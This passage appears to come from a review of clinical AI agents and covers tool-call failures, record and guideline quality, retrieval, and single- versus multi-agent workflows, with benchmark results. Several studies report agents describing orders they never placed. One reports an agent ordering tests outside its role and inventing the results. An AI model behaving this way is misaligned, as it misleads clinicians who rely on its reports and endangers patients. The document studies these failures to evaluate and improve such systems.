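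The tools were much less useful to other models. GPT-4 made 56 of the 64 necessary calls successfully and left out the other eight. With nearly the same instructions, Llama 3 70B completed only 39.1% of the necessary calls and Mixtral 8x7B only 7.8%. Both often chose the right tool but gave it invalid parameters, which crashed the program.

The benefit of calculators also depends on the model, but which model benefits more depends on the measure. Ahn describes an evaluation by Goodell and colleagues in which purpose-built calculators cut wrong answers to clinical calculations from 88% to 16% for agents based on Llama, and from 64% to 4.8% for agents based on GPT. Llama's share of correct answers rose more, by 72 percentage points compared with 59 for GPT, which makes the interaction effect about −13 points. But GPT's errors fell by a larger factor, 13 compared with 5.5 for Llama.

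Tools can also make a good model worse. *MedCTA* (Ashraf, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 107 tasks involving medical images and documents, with five tools for jobs such as describing an image or reading the text in it. GPT-5.4 scored 60.7% when it answered directly from the material, but 31.5% when it had to use the tools. When the researchers chose the right tool for it at each step, it still scored only 49.5%. The same help raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 31.3% to 66.4%.

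Ashraf and colleagues blame the models' poor control of the loop. In many runs, the models broke the required format for tool calls or stopped before they had the evidence. The harness may also be at fault. By their count, Claude Opus 4.6 supplied acceptable parameters in only 0.6% of steps. In *PhysicianBench*, Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues (2026) ran the same model in a different harness, where it averaged 25 tool calls per task and completed 31.7% of long clinical tasks in a FHIR record. The tasks differ, so the comparison is loose, but since the model could make so many calls in *PhysicianBench*, the first harness probably didn't suit it.

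### How tool calls fail

First, a call can fail because the model picks the wrong tool, or none. For the woman with appendicitis, it might prescribe the antibiotic without opening her allergy list. In *MedCTA*, 41.6% of failures began with an error in tool selection, and nearly all runs made fewer calls than the reference solution. Software can't determine in general which tool a case needs, but it can enforce a specific rule, such as blocking any antibiotic order until the agent has read the allergies.

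Bad parameters are easier to catch when they break the format. *Cura 1T* (2026), a report on a language model for healthcare, describes such format errors as the main problem on MedAgentBench, a set of 300 tasks in a simulated EHR. The base model often identified the right clinical action, but its order failed because of a missing field or a wrong code. Three rounds of changes raised the success rate from 84.7% to 97.3%. Two rounds trained the model on examples of correct orders and other tool use, and the third fixed a bug in the harness, so not all of the gain came from improving the model.

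*Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents in Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR)* (2026) explains that one malformed search parameter can return an empty result with no error message. If the agent misspells a parameter while searching for allergies, it may get an empty list and conclude that the patient has none. A harness can prevent this by checking the parameter names before it sends the search. A format check would not catch a dose of 10 grams entered instead of 1 gram, because the order is still well formed. Catching that error requires a rule about the drug.

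A third failure is to trust a wrong result. The mutation predictor in the cancer study, for example, gave a probability and could be wrong. In two cases its result contradicted the patient's file, and GPT-4 pointed out the conflict and recommended another genetic test. That was sensible, but GPT-4 had the file to check the result against. A range check can reject an impossible laboratory value but won't catch a false one that looks normal.

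Models also ignore correct results. In *PhysicianBench*, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that a patient was not taking a stomach-acid drug, although the record listed one. Software can check an agent's statement against a coded entry, such as a drug or a blood value, but checking it against a sentence in a clinician's note is much harder.

Finally, an agent may report an action that it never took. *PhysicianBench* is well suited to detecting this because its graders check the record for the order itself. Liu and colleagues closely examined two models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, and found that their most common action failure was writing the correct action in the note without creating the order. Across all 12 models, failures to act made up between 14% and 21% of the failed checks, and Liu and colleagues conclude that the problem is largely independent of a model's ability. The figures don't support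 this, because stronger models fail fewer checks overall, so a similar share of those checks means fewer failures to act. GPT-5.5, the strongest model, had fewer of them than Claude Opus 4.6.

MedAgentBench returns a success message for every readable order but stores nothing, so it can't detect the problem by checking the record. *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026) confirmed this over 1,000 runs, in which agents sent 189 requests for services such as tests and referrals and none appeared in the record.

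### What fixed rules can catch

A deterministic check is a rule that always gives the same verdict on the same input. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, measured how well such checks work by copying correct runs on MedAgentBench tasks and inserting one error into each of the 416 copies. A rule-based checker with access to the record then looked for the errors, as did six language models given the full trace.

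| Inserted error | Caught by the rules | Caught by most of the six models |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 100% | 100% |
| Dose ten times too high or too low | 100% | 100% |
| Required laboratory check skipped | 100% | 95% |
| Order reported but never placed | 100% | 90% |
| Decision contradicts the laboratory result | 100% | 85% |
| Laboratory value misreported | 70% | 35% |
| Wrong unit | 30% | 100% |
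| Valid code for the wrong test, drug or referral | 0% | 100% |

The rules caught 71% of all errors, and the rules and the majority of models together caught 97%. The perfect scores are partly due to Ghafouri designing both the errors and the checker. The tasks also suited fixed rules. Replacing potassium, for instance, follows a protocol that sets the dose from the blood level, so the software can calculate the right answer. No such formula exists for choosing among several acceptable antibiotics before an operation.

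Fixed rules could score higher than this checker did. A hospital could easily list the permitted units for each drug, which would catch many of the unit errors the checker missed. Wrong codes are harder to catch because the code for a different blood test is still valid. A rule can reject it only if the software can also check which test the doctor or the protocol called for.

Ghafouri also applied the checker to 1,260 unaltered runs by two open models, gpt-oss 120B and Qwen3 32B, and a quarter of the runs broke at least one rule. The most common problems were missing laboratory checks, incorrect orders and actions that the agent reported but did not submit. The benchmark's own grader missed some faults. In 9 of the 587 runs it accepted, the agent correctly placed no order but did not look up the laboratory result that would justify the decision. A doctor who reviews only queued orders would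 miss these cases.

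## How records, guidelines and literature shape the result

If the woman with appendicitis is allergic to an antibiotic and nobody recorded the allergy, an order for that drug can pass every format check and still harm her, even though the model and the tools worked properly. An agent depends on three kinds of data: the patient's record; general medical knowledge, such as guidelines, research papers and drug formularies (reference works on medicines and their doses); and local rules, such as which drugs the hospital stocks and which surgeon takes referrals at night. All three can go wrong in much the same ways.

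| Fault | Patient's record | Medical knowledge | Local rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing | Nobody recorded her allergy | The agent can open only a trial's abstract | The agent has no list of the scans available at night |
| Out of date | The list includes a drug she stopped last year | The agent finds the previous edition of a guideline | The stock list includes an antibiotic that ran out yesterday |
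| Contradictory | Two letters disagree on which ovary she had removed | Two medical societies prefer different antibiotics | The surgeons and the pharmacy have different first choices |
| Copied forward | Each new note repeats an unchecked "no allergies" | A review repeats advice that its source has withdrawn | A policy copied from another hospital names a clinic that doesn't exist here |

The patient can often correct errors in her own record if someone asks her, but she can't correct a guideline. Information about what the hospital's pharmacy stocks has to come from the hospital.

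### Gaps and false entries in the patient's record

Some gaps now come from AI scribes, programs that listen to a consultation and draft the note. *One note in three* (2026), a study of three scribes already in use, describes a consultation where the clinician asked about allergies and prescribed a drug, but the note didn't mention allergies. Another note, from a telephone call, included examination findings even though nobody had examined the patient. An agent that reads that note later has no obvious reason to doubt it.

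A good agent should at least notice when the record can't answer a question. *EHR-RobustGym* (Qiao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,008 pairs of questions about the MIMIC-IV hospital records. The records were left unchanged, but the questions in each pair differed in one condition, so that only one could be answered. For example, one unanswerable question asked for the first insulin dose after a patient's potassium rose above a certain level, but the only dose had been given an hour earlier. On average, seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, succeeded on 62.2% of the answerable questions and 37.9% of the unanswerable ones.

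The drop overstates how often the models invented an answer. To get credit on an unanswerable question, a model had to withhold the answer and show from the record why there was none. GPT-4.1 withheld an answer 80.6% of the time, but only about a third of those refusals came with adequate evidence, so it scored 28.5%. Instructions to check the evidence changed the seven models' scores on unanswerable questions by between −0.5 and +6.1 points. Training had a much larger effect on Qwen3-14B, a small open model, raising its score from 5.9% to 62.6% on these questions and from 12.1% to 70.4% on the answerable ones. How much harm a gap in the record does therefore depends partly on the model.

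In a separate training run, the same model improved on five other sets of EHR questions, though its score on the hardest, EHR-Complex, rose only from 6.8% to 9.0%. These results are a weak substitute for testing an unchanged agent at another hospital, because the questions differed too and EHR-Complex draws on the same MIMIC-IV records.

Plausible false entries are a different problem, because the agent does find an answer. Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows*, invented 48 radiology cases. For 43 of them, they also wrote a version with one misleading outside document, such as a transfer letter that placed a collapsed lung on the wrong side. Six agents, running on models such as Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol, documented findings, prepared cases for a tumour board or updated follow-up plans. The agents made at least one serious error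 in 14.9% of runs on the clean versions and 25.0% on the misleading ones. Because there were so few cases, both figures have a margin of error of at least seven percentage points.

The agents opened the misleading document in 83% of runs, whether or not they went on to make a serious error, and 58% of the seriously wrong statements they wrote in these cases cited it. So the agents had mostly found the document and treated it as true. Fixed rules can confirm that a letter exists and belongs to the right patient, but they can't determine which lung has collapsed. Even with such rules and a second model checking every entry, 17.4% of runs on the misleading versions ended with a serious error. Eminovic and colleagues suggest flagging any statement that conflicts with another source, which would help with the collapsed lung because the department's own report gave the correct side.

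Agents outside medicine behave similarly. *AgentPerturb* (2026) found that they rarely questioned altered inputs and often passed errors on without checking them. Medical language may make this problem worse. *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation* summarises a study by Omar and colleagues of 20 models, whose safety filters could not reliably distinguish true claims from fabricated ones when the claims were in familiar clinical wording.

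### Text that travels from note to note

Clinicians often paste parts of old notes into new ones, and records now also contain AI-written summaries. Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, padded the records of 300 hospital admissions and had a model, Gemma-4-26B, summarise each stay. Passages copied from earlier notes did little harm, even when the padding made up half the record. AI-written summaries of the earlier notes did more harm, lowering the rated accuracy of the final summary by 0.47 points on a five-point scale compared with copied snippets of the same length. This effect was about half as large as the normal variation between runs, so nobody would notice it in a single patient. Copied notes that a model had reworded without changing the content did no measurable harm, so AI phrasing does not explain the effect.

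Copying an error forward is more dangerous than copying too much. Liu and colleagues added an unsupported diagnosis to a note, worded as a possibility, and checked whether it reappeared in the summary. Diagnoses that often accompany the patient's main illness reappeared in 24.6% of cases, and those that rarely do reappeared in 16.1%. Summaries that repeated the diagnosis nearly always still called it possible, and the standard measures of summary quality didn't detect the change. A clinician who reviewed 24 cases considered only 14 of the planted diagnoses unsupported. Seven of those 14 reached the summary, and the clinician thought five of the seven would probably lead to unnecessary tests or a change in care.

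A correct and complete record can still mislead an agent that reads too little of it. *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a patient whose family doctor noted forgetfulness ten years ago. A neurologist noted five years ago that the patient was getting lost, and a psychiatrist noted apathy two years ago. Together the entries suggest dementia, but a search of last year's notes would find none of them.

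### How an agent finds a guideline, and how it misses

AMIE, a Google research system that uses one agent to talk with patients and another to plan their care, is a good example of retrieval. In *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*, Liévin, Palepu and colleagues (2026) gave it 627 guideline documents. These contain about 10.5 million tokens, five times more than its model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, can process at once, so AMIE has to select what to retrieve.

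Before any patient arrives, a model writes a short abstract of each document. An embedding model then turns the title and abstract into a list of numbers, giving similar numbers to texts with similar meanings. When a case comes in, AMIE writes up to five search queries, and the harness finds the documents whose numbers best match those of the queries. The harness has room for 256,000 tokens, or about six guidelines. AMIE reads the selected guidelines in full, drafts four plans, merges them into one and cites the guidelines that support its recommendations.

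The right guideline may not be among the six. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens with a different retrieval method. They generated 3,200 cases from *BMJ Best Practice*, a reference work with a separate monograph for each topic, and let Gemini 3.8 Flash pick up to five titles from a list of 354. Its picks included the right one in 97.3% of cases about treatment but only 56.1% of cases about possible diagnoses. Most titles are names of diseases, so it is hard to choose the right one before the diagnosis is known. For example, a guideline on pregnancy outside the womb is easy to find only if that diagnosis is already suspected. The strongest models still scored around 90% on the diagnosis cases, so the harm from missing the right title is limited.

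If only six guidelines fit, the one ranked seventh goes unused. Including more documents makes it more likely that the right one is among them, but Bergamaschi and colleagues found that beyond three titles, the extra documents largely cancelled out this benefit. Models also did better with a short excerpt than with the full monograph, which covers many patient groups and several lines of treatment.

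With the right excerpt, Gemini 3.8 Flash's plans met the recommendation in 96.2% of cases, compared with 83.1% without any reference. That 13.1-point gain is larger than the 11.5-point gap between the weakest and strongest of the seven Gemini models when none had a reference. But the comparison overstates the benefit of the excerpt, which was close to an answer key because the researchers had generated both the cases and the marking criteria from the monographs that supplied the excerpts.

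Models can also misread the right passage. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (Zeng, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 1,709 changes between successive editions of guidelines. Each model received the old recommendation with evidence from the new guideline and had to write an updated recommendation. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model, reflected the change in 98.0% of its answers but included every clinically important part of it in only 77.9%. For instance, an answer might name the new drug but omit that it is only for patients with healthy kidneys.

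Many of these omissions were harmless, and the researchers probably caused some of them by asking for concise answers. Two physicians checked 300 answers from a much smaller model, Qwen3-4B, and found 144 incomplete, including 61 that were clinically wrong. When Zeng and colleagues told Qwen3-4B to prioritize the new evidence, the share of answers that kept outdated advice fell from 5.9% to 4.3%, but the share of complete answers barely changed.

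### Old and conflicting guidelines

Giving a model an outdated guideline can be worse than giving it none. Bergamaschi and colleagues wrote 630 cases around recommendations that had changed since December 2025. Without a reference, the seven Gemini models gave the current recommendation in 70.9% of cases on average. Web search raised that average by 4.6 percentage points and the new edition of the guideline raised it by 15.0, but with the old edition every model scored well below its result without a reference. This is partly a good sign, since a model that follows the document it is given can also follow a hospital's own instructions, but somebody has to keep old editions out of the document collection. *SentryLine* (2026), which presents a question-answering system for cancer care, claims that no earlier clinical system of this kind detected superseded recommendations.

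Even the latest edition of a guideline can be out of date, because new evidence can appear before the publisher revises it. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the cancer drug sacituzumab govitecan as an example. A 2024 European urology guideline recommended considering it, but the confirmatory evidence was negative and a withdrawal followed. A model that recalls only the early response rate can argue for the drug with good references, which make the mistake harder to spot.

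Current guidelines also conflict with one another, especially for patients with several diseases, as *Neuro-Symbolic Resolution of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines* (2026) points out. An arthritis guideline may recommend an anti-inflammatory painkiller that a kidney disease guideline advises against. Better retrieval would find both guidelines, but the model would still have to choose between them.

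### A medication test with the book closed and open

RxQA, a test that Liévin and colleagues built from the drug formularies of the United States and Britain, most clearly measures what a reference source adds. It has 600 multiple-choice questions with four options each. Gemini 1.5 Flash drafted them from the drug labels, and the researchers kept questions that it could answer correctly only with the label. Pharmacists then revised the questions and rated their difficulty. Three primary care physicians in each country answered every question for their country, first from memory and then with the relevant label. AMIE also answered with and without the formularies, but it had to find the right entry itself.

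| Questions | Who answered | Without reference | With reference | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 282 easier | AMIE | 52.8% | 73.8% | 21.0 |
| 282 easier | Physicians | 46.6% | 67.4% | 20.8 |
| 318 harder | AMIE | 50.6% | 57.9% | 7.3 |
| 318 harder | Physicians | 41.5% | 47.8% | 6.3 |

All four gains were statistically significant, though the physicians' gain on the harder questions only barely was (P = 0.045). AMIE's lead over the physicians was significant on the harder questions, both without the reference (P = 0.013) and with it (P < 0.001), but not on the easier ones.

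The same source helped AMIE and the physicians almost equally. The interaction effect, the difference between AMIE's gain and the physicians', is 0.2 points on the easier questions and 1.0 on the harder ones. On this test, the benefit of the source depended little on who used it, which is evidence against the view that the parts of an agent always interact strongly. The evidence isn't conclusive, because choosing questions that Gemini 1.5 Flash couldn't answer unaided probably inflated the gain for AMIE, which runs on that model. The physicians may also have gained from seeing each question twice.

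The physicians had the right label in front of them and still got more than half of the hard questions wrong, so failed retrieval can't explain their errors. A label may list every warning, but the reader still has to work out which one matters for a patient with two other diseases. Some of the questions may also be flawed, since the harder group includes those that pharmacists rated "impossible". Newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did about as well as AMIE when the researchers gave them the labels directly.

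### Papers and records that the agent cannot open

Sources help an agent only if it can open them. Kantor points out that agents often can't access journal articles and patient records that their users are entitled to read. An agent at a university hospital with journal subscriptions may have access to less of the medical literature than a high school student with a web browser. It relies instead on abstracts and preprints. An abstract usually gives the main result but may leave out the dosing schedule, the rarer side effects and the kinds of patients the trial excluded. The agent could therefore cite a real trial accurately but apply its result to a kind of patient the trial excluded.

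Kantor blames a confusion between two uses of an article. A company that trains a model on an article uses it as raw material, while an agent that fetches one for a subscriber does much the same job as a citation manager. The argument is persuasive for a doctor's agent that opens ten papers, but less so for one that downloads ten thousand overnight. Kantor gives no figures on how often the missing text changes an agent's answer.

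Patient records are a harder case because a doctor may be able to open any chart in the hospital but has a reason to open only a few. An agent with the same login could read them all.

### Local rules as data

Medical advice also has to fit local practice. Bergamaschi and colleagues tested this across regions with 731 pairs of cases in which the US and international editions of *BMJ Best Practice* differ. Without a reference, the seven Gemini models scored 11.1 points higher on the US cases than on the international ones. On the international cases, they sometimes used British terms, such as 999 for the emergency number, but applied American thresholds for diagnosis or treatment. The British terms might easily lead a British doctor to assume that the advice followed British practice too.

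Web search raised the international scores by 4.2 points. The matching edition raised them by 18.9 points, but the models still averaged only 77.0%. The wrong region's edition sharply lowered scores on both sets.

Liévin and colleagues suggest that a clinic in a poorer country could swap AMIE's British guidelines for World Health Organization ones, and that a hospital with a drug shortage could simply revise the guidelines it gives the system. They didn't test either change. The regional results suggest that the swap would help a great deal but leave many errors.

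A single hospital's rules are harder to supply, because no publisher prints them and a web search may not find them. Some are already built into its ordering software. As Liévin and colleagues note, such systems often accept only approved drugs and fill in standard doses, which would probably have improved AMIE's prescriptions. An agent that orders through this software has to follow those rules even if its model was never given them. But if only the staff know a rule, the agent can't follow it until someone writes it down.

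## How the order of steps and the division of labour matter

Before the ultrasound, either appendicitis or a twisted ovary could have explained the 34-year-old woman's pain. Appendicitis usually builds up over hours, while a twisted ovary tends to hurt suddenly, and surgeons have to operate quickly to save it. Suppose she mentions halfway through the conversation that the pain started suddenly while she was running. A good agent would then try to get a pelvic ultrasound sooner, but whether it succeeds depends partly on the workflow, even if the model, tools and data stay the same.

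### Four workflows for one patient

| Workflow | When she mentions the sudden pain | Gains | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sequence written by engineers | The program orders the usual tests in the usual order | No patient misses the pregnancy test, and engineers can test every path | It can't respond to anything the engineers didn't foresee |
| Single agent that chooses its own steps | The model can move the ultrasound forward | It can adapt, and it has the whole history in one place | It may skip a step or stop too early, and its input keeps growing |
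| Orchestrator with specialist agents | The agent taking the history has to pass the detail to the agent ordering scans | Each agent has a short input and a narrow job | Details can disappear between agents |
| Panel of agents that debate | A "gynaecologist" can argue for a twisted ovary against a "surgeon" who suspects the appendix | The first diagnosis gets a second look | It needs more model calls, and agents may abandon a right answer |

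An orchestrator is a program or model that assigns subtasks and combines the answers. According to a count cited by Yi and colleagues, 45% of clinical multi-agent studies use agents in sequence, where each passes its output to the next, 36% use a supervising agent, and 9% use voting. Many systems mix these types. MIRA, for instance, is mostly a single agent, but it can call a second model to produce a plan.

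*Evaluating Multi-Agent LLM Architectures for Rare Disease Diagnosis* (Almasoud, 2026) tested GPT-5.1 in four arrangements on the same 302 descriptions of patients with rare diseases, giving half credit for near misses. A single call to the model scored 48.5%. A chain of "resident", "senior resident" and "attending", which narrowed three candidate diagnoses to one, scored 50.0%, and three specialists with a chairman scored 49.8%. These three scores are too close to rank. The fourth arrangement, a debate, scored only 27.3%.

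In the debate, one agent proposed a diagnosis, a critic attacked it, the first agent defended it and a judge decided. The right diagnosis came up during the exchange in 44.0% of cases, so the judge often had it available and rejected it. Almasoud had told the critic to find contradictory evidence however strong the proposal was, and it produced plausible objections to correct diagnoses. When the critic had the right answer, the first agent's defence often persuaded the judge to reject it. This result applies to one rather crude form of debate. In the published outline of the procedure, the judge's instructions also include the arguments but not the patient's case, which probably made its decisions worse.

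### How errors accumulate

Safavi-Naini and colleagues warn that a single misread laboratory value can pass silently through an agent's workflow into a wrong diagnosis and then a harmful recommendation. Long workflows give such errors many chances to start. If a workup has n dependent steps, the agent gets each one wrong with probability e, and a check after each step catches and corrects a share c of the errors, the probability that every step ends up right is

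$$P = (1 - e(1 - c))^n$$

If a workflow has 50 steps that are each right 99% of the time, and nothing checks them, the chance that every step is right is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%. A check that catches 80% of the errors lowers the error rate per step from 1% to 0.2% and raises that chance to 0.998⁵⁰, or about 90%. Getting the same improvement from a better model alone is hard, because the model would have to make one fifth as many errors.

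The formula assumes that errors are independent, but they usually aren't. Whether its result is too high or too low depends on which errors occur together. If errors cluster in a few difficult patients, more than 60% of workups will be free of errors even without a check. In the extreme case, where all the errors occur in one patient in a hundred, 99% of workups are free of errors.

Checking works much less well if the checker shares the errors of the agent it checks. Suppose the model wrongly believes that a normal white cell count rules out appendicitis. A second copy of the model will probably approve that step. If half of all errors are shared, and the copy catches none of those but 80% of the rest, it catches 40% of errors overall and P is only about 74%. A fixed rule that fails on different cases from the agent may therefore be a better checker than a more capable model.

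Using a different model helps less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors are correlated, and more strongly when the models are accurate or come from the same developer. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, the same 330 maths problems. All 67 failed on 17 of them, which would almost never happen if their errors were independent. Voting can't produce a correct answer that no model gave, and Chen found that combining models rarely beat the best single one. This evidence comes from mathematics, but nothing about medicine suggests that models trained on much the same textbooks would err more independently there.

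### Agreement after a discussion

*Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal* (Nguyen Van, Kieu Thi Thu and colleagues, 2026) recorded how agents changed their answers. Three copies of a model, each playing a different specialist, answered a medical exam question separately. A coordinator summarised their analyses, and each agent then read the summary and voted again. The study tested three open models on US exam questions and on a Vietnamese set.

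The agents agreed more often after the consultation, but their agreement was a less reliable sign that the answer was right. On the US questions, unanimous final answers were right 81% to 94% of the time, depending on the model, if the agents had also been unanimous at the start, but only 58% to 63% of the time if they had started out split two to one. When the dissenting agent was the one with the correct answer, it switched to the majority's wrong answer in 59% to 72% of cases.

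A harness that refers split votes to a doctor should count the votes before the agents consult each other, because early agreement separates right answers from wrong ones better than final agreement does. The researchers measured this by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has less agreement behind it than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. Agreement before the consultation scored 62% to 69%, and agreement after it scored 54% to 57%, where chance is 50%. In one test with Qwen3-32B, referring the fifth of questions with the least initial agreement left an error rate of 10.2% among the rest, compared with 15.5% when the final votes determined which questions to refer.

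The consultation didn't make the answers more accurate either. Even with nine model calls, it was never clearly better than asking the same model five times and taking the most common answer, and on the US questions it was clearly worse for two of the three models. Longer discussions among stronger models might do better, since these agents exchanged only a summary of a few sentences and Qwen3's reasoning mode was off. But replacing the summary with the full analyses, or using three different models, didn't restore the value of agreement. *The Consistency Illusion* (2026) adds that agents who agree on an answer may have reached it through different reasoning, so a unanimous panel may have no single explanation to give the doctor.

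### Information lost between specialists

In *The Optimization Paradox in Clinical AI Multi-Agent Systems*, Bedi, Mlauzi and colleagues (2025) studied cases much like the woman's, using the records of 2,400 real patients with abdominal pain who had appendicitis, pancreatitis, or an inflamed gallbladder or colon. They split the work into three tasks, which were ordering tests, interpreting laboratory values and making the diagnosis. They measured eight models on each task, then combined the best performer on each into a "best of breed" system, in which GPT-4o ordered the tests, GPT-4.1 interpreted the values and Gemini 2.0 Flash made the diagnosis.

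On 1,190 new cases, the best-of-breed team diagnosed only 67.7% correctly, compared with 75.6% for the best single agent and 77.4% for the best of the other teams. The last two figures are slightly inflated because the researchers picked those systems after seeing the results. Even so, the best-of-breed team beat just one of the eight single agents and two of the 25 other teams. The best team used two of the same models but swapped their jobs, with Gemini 2.0 Flash ordering the tests and reading the values and GPT-4o making the diagnosis.

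GPT-4o stopped ordering tests too early in 7.1% of cases, often without the scan that would have settled the diagnosis. Gemini, whose role did not include ordering tests, then tried to order them itself and made up the results. This happened in 13.9% of cases, compared with under 1% in the best team. The orchestrator only passed cases forward, so the diagnosing agent could not send one back for a scan. A single agent that identified the missing scan could have ordered it.

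Bedi and colleagues blame poor compatibility between models, but the way they chose the best model for each step may be as much to blame. They chose GPT-4o to order tests because it covered the most recommended categories per test ordered, a score that favours models that order few tests. Across all the systems, this score was unrelated to diagnostic accuracy, so choosing by a better score might have produced a better team. A hospital that buys its components separately would face the same problem, because it can't easily know which score predicts how well they will work together. This is the clearest case so far in which components' separate results don't predict their combined performance. It doesn't show that teams are generally worse, since teams and single agents were about equally accurate overall.

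### Eighty tasks at once

Dividing the work helps most when the tasks are unrelated. In *Orchestrated multi agents sustain accuracy under clinical-scale workloads*, Klang, Omar and colleagues (2026) gave agents batches of 5 to 80 tasks of three kinds: finding research abstracts, extracting fields from discharge notes and calculating drug doses. Either a single agent received the whole batch, or an orchestrator gave each task to a separate worker with a single tool.

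Averaged over four models, the workers' accuracy fell from 90.6% with five tasks to 65.3% with eighty, while the single agent's fell from 73.1% to 16.6%. Results varied widely between models. With GPT-4.1-mini, the strongest of the four, both arrangements scored 96% on five tasks. At eighty tasks, the workers still scored 91.4%, but the single agent scored 33.9%. The single agent also used 3.9 million tokens, 65 times as many as the workers, probably because every new call had to include the history of the other tasks. The workers took about three times as long as the single agent on five tasks but only about a third as long on eighty.

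This is good evidence for keeping unrelated tasks apart, but not for teamwork, because the workers never had to cooperate. A simple loop that called the same model once for each task, with no orchestrator, might have done just as well, but the study didn't test one. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* recommends comparing an agentic system with the strongest simpler workflow that can do the job, which here would be that loop. The models were also small or old, and one, Llama 2 70B, dates from 2023.

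When there is only one task, an orchestrator can add overhead without improving results. *OpenAI single-agent LLM architecture reduces computational overhead relative to multi-agent orchestration* tested decisions for a simulated Mars rover. With GPT-5.5, consulting several specialist agents took 36 seconds per decision instead of 6 and used nearly six times as many tokens, with no better results.

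### One model playing five doctors

Microsoft's MAI-DxO, described in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), is a panel of five roles played by one model. "Dr. Hypothesis" keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diagnoses, and "Dr. Test-Chooser" chooses up to three tests that best distinguish between them. "Dr. Challenger" looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis. "Dr. Stewardship" objects to expensive tests that add little, and "Dr. Checklist" checks the panel's consistency and the names of the tests. The panel then asks questions, orders tests or commits to a diagnosis.

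The researchers turned 304 difficult NEJM cases into interactive ones. The model started with a few sentences and had to request everything else from a second model that had the full case. If the original report didn't mention a test, the second model generated a plausible result, so unusual but sensible requests still got an answer. Another program priced the tests, and each visit cost a further $300.

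| Set-up, all with OpenAI's o3 | Correct diagnosis | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| o3 without the panel | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| Panel without a budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Panel that sees prices and has a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| Several panels, with a final panel choosing the answer | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The main result for a single panel is the cost saving, which was statistically significant, while the 3.3-point gain in accuracy was not. Across all the models tested, the panel raised accuracy by an average of 11 points, with larger gains for weaker models.

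In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. Without the panel, o3 suspected poisoning by antibiotics, ordered a brain MRI and other tests for $3,431, and got the diagnosis wrong. The panel considered poisons in the hospital from the first round and asked about hand sanitiser before ordering anything. The patient admitted drinking it, and the total cost was $795. Asking first was cheaper because a question costs almost nothing and can make a scan unnecessary.

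Nori and colleagues credit the division into roles. But one panel member's only job was to save money, while o3 without the panel had instructions to order enough tests to reach a diagnosis, with no mention of cost. Adding one sentence asking o3 to avoid unnecessary tests might have produced much of the saving, but they didn't test this.

The challenger on MAI-DxO's panel was at least as argumentative as the critic in Almasoud's debate, yet the panel did well. One likely reason is that the challenger could propose a test to disprove the leading diagnosis, so a laboratory result could settle the argument. Almasoud's judge had to decide by how persuasive the arguments were.

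On the 56 most recent cases, the panel also spent less when it ordered tests one at a time ($3,991) than when it ordered them in batches ($5,084), since an early result can make the next test unnecessary. Its accuracy was 83.9% either way. A real patient might still prefer batches, because they can mean fewer blood draws and because someone with a twisted ovary can't wait for the results to come back one after another.

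On the same 56 cases, 21 doctors diagnosed 19.9% correctly at an average cost of $2,963. They were generalists who could not look anything up or consult a colleague, so their score is a poor measure of what a hospital would achieve. All the patients were seriously ill, so the study doesn't measure how often the panel would diagnose a rare disease in a healthy person.

### A fast agent and a slow one

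Liévin and colleagues gave AMIE, the Google system from the previous section, separate agents for conversation and planning because a patient in a text chat expects an answer within seconds, but planning treatment from several long guidelines takes longer.

For each message, the dialogue agent makes three quick model calls to decide what to ask or answer, draft a reply and revise it. It also keeps a record that carries over from visit to visit and contains a summary of the patient, the likely diagnoses and the current plan. It calls the planning agent as a tool. The researchers aimed for the planning agent to respond within a minute, so that the conversation wouldn't run too far ahead of the plan.

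The planner has to fill in a fixed structure, first analysing the patient, then setting goals, and only then listing tests and treatments, with a source for each. The harness enforces this with the kind of token masking that MIRA uses, so the planner can't skip the analysis or cite a guideline outside the permitted set. It can still cite a real guideline for something the guideline doesn't recommend.

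To compare AMIE with doctors, the researchers wrote 100 scenarios, each with three visits over which the illness developed and test results came in. Trained actors played every patient twice by text chat, once with AMIE and once with one of 21 primary care physicians. Neither the actors nor the three specialists who rated each plan knew which was which.

| Plan appropriate overall | AMIE | Physicians |
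|---|---|---|
| First visit | 95% | 72% |
| Second visit | 96% | 80% |
| Third visit | 98% | 81% |

All three differences were statistically significant. The gap was wider for precision. The specialists considered AMIE's treatment recommendations precise enough in 96% of first visits, and the physicians' in 62%. A physician might write "give an antibiotic" where AMIE named the drug, dose and duration. In a clinic, the ordering software would have made the physician fill in those details, so this part of the gap is probably weak evidence of how well physicians treat patients.

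The scenarios also suited AMIE. Liévin and colleagues built them around British guidelines, while the physicians worked in Canada and India. The physicians could search the same collection of guidelines as AMIE, with no time limit after the chat, but AMIE could read several guidelines in full for every plan. The cardiologist Topol, in *Agentic AI Comes to Medicine*, questions whether following guidelines so closely is good, because they don't account for a particular patient's fears, past experiences or finances. Liévin and colleagues recorded deliberate departures from the guidelines, but on several of their rating scales, plans scored higher for following them.

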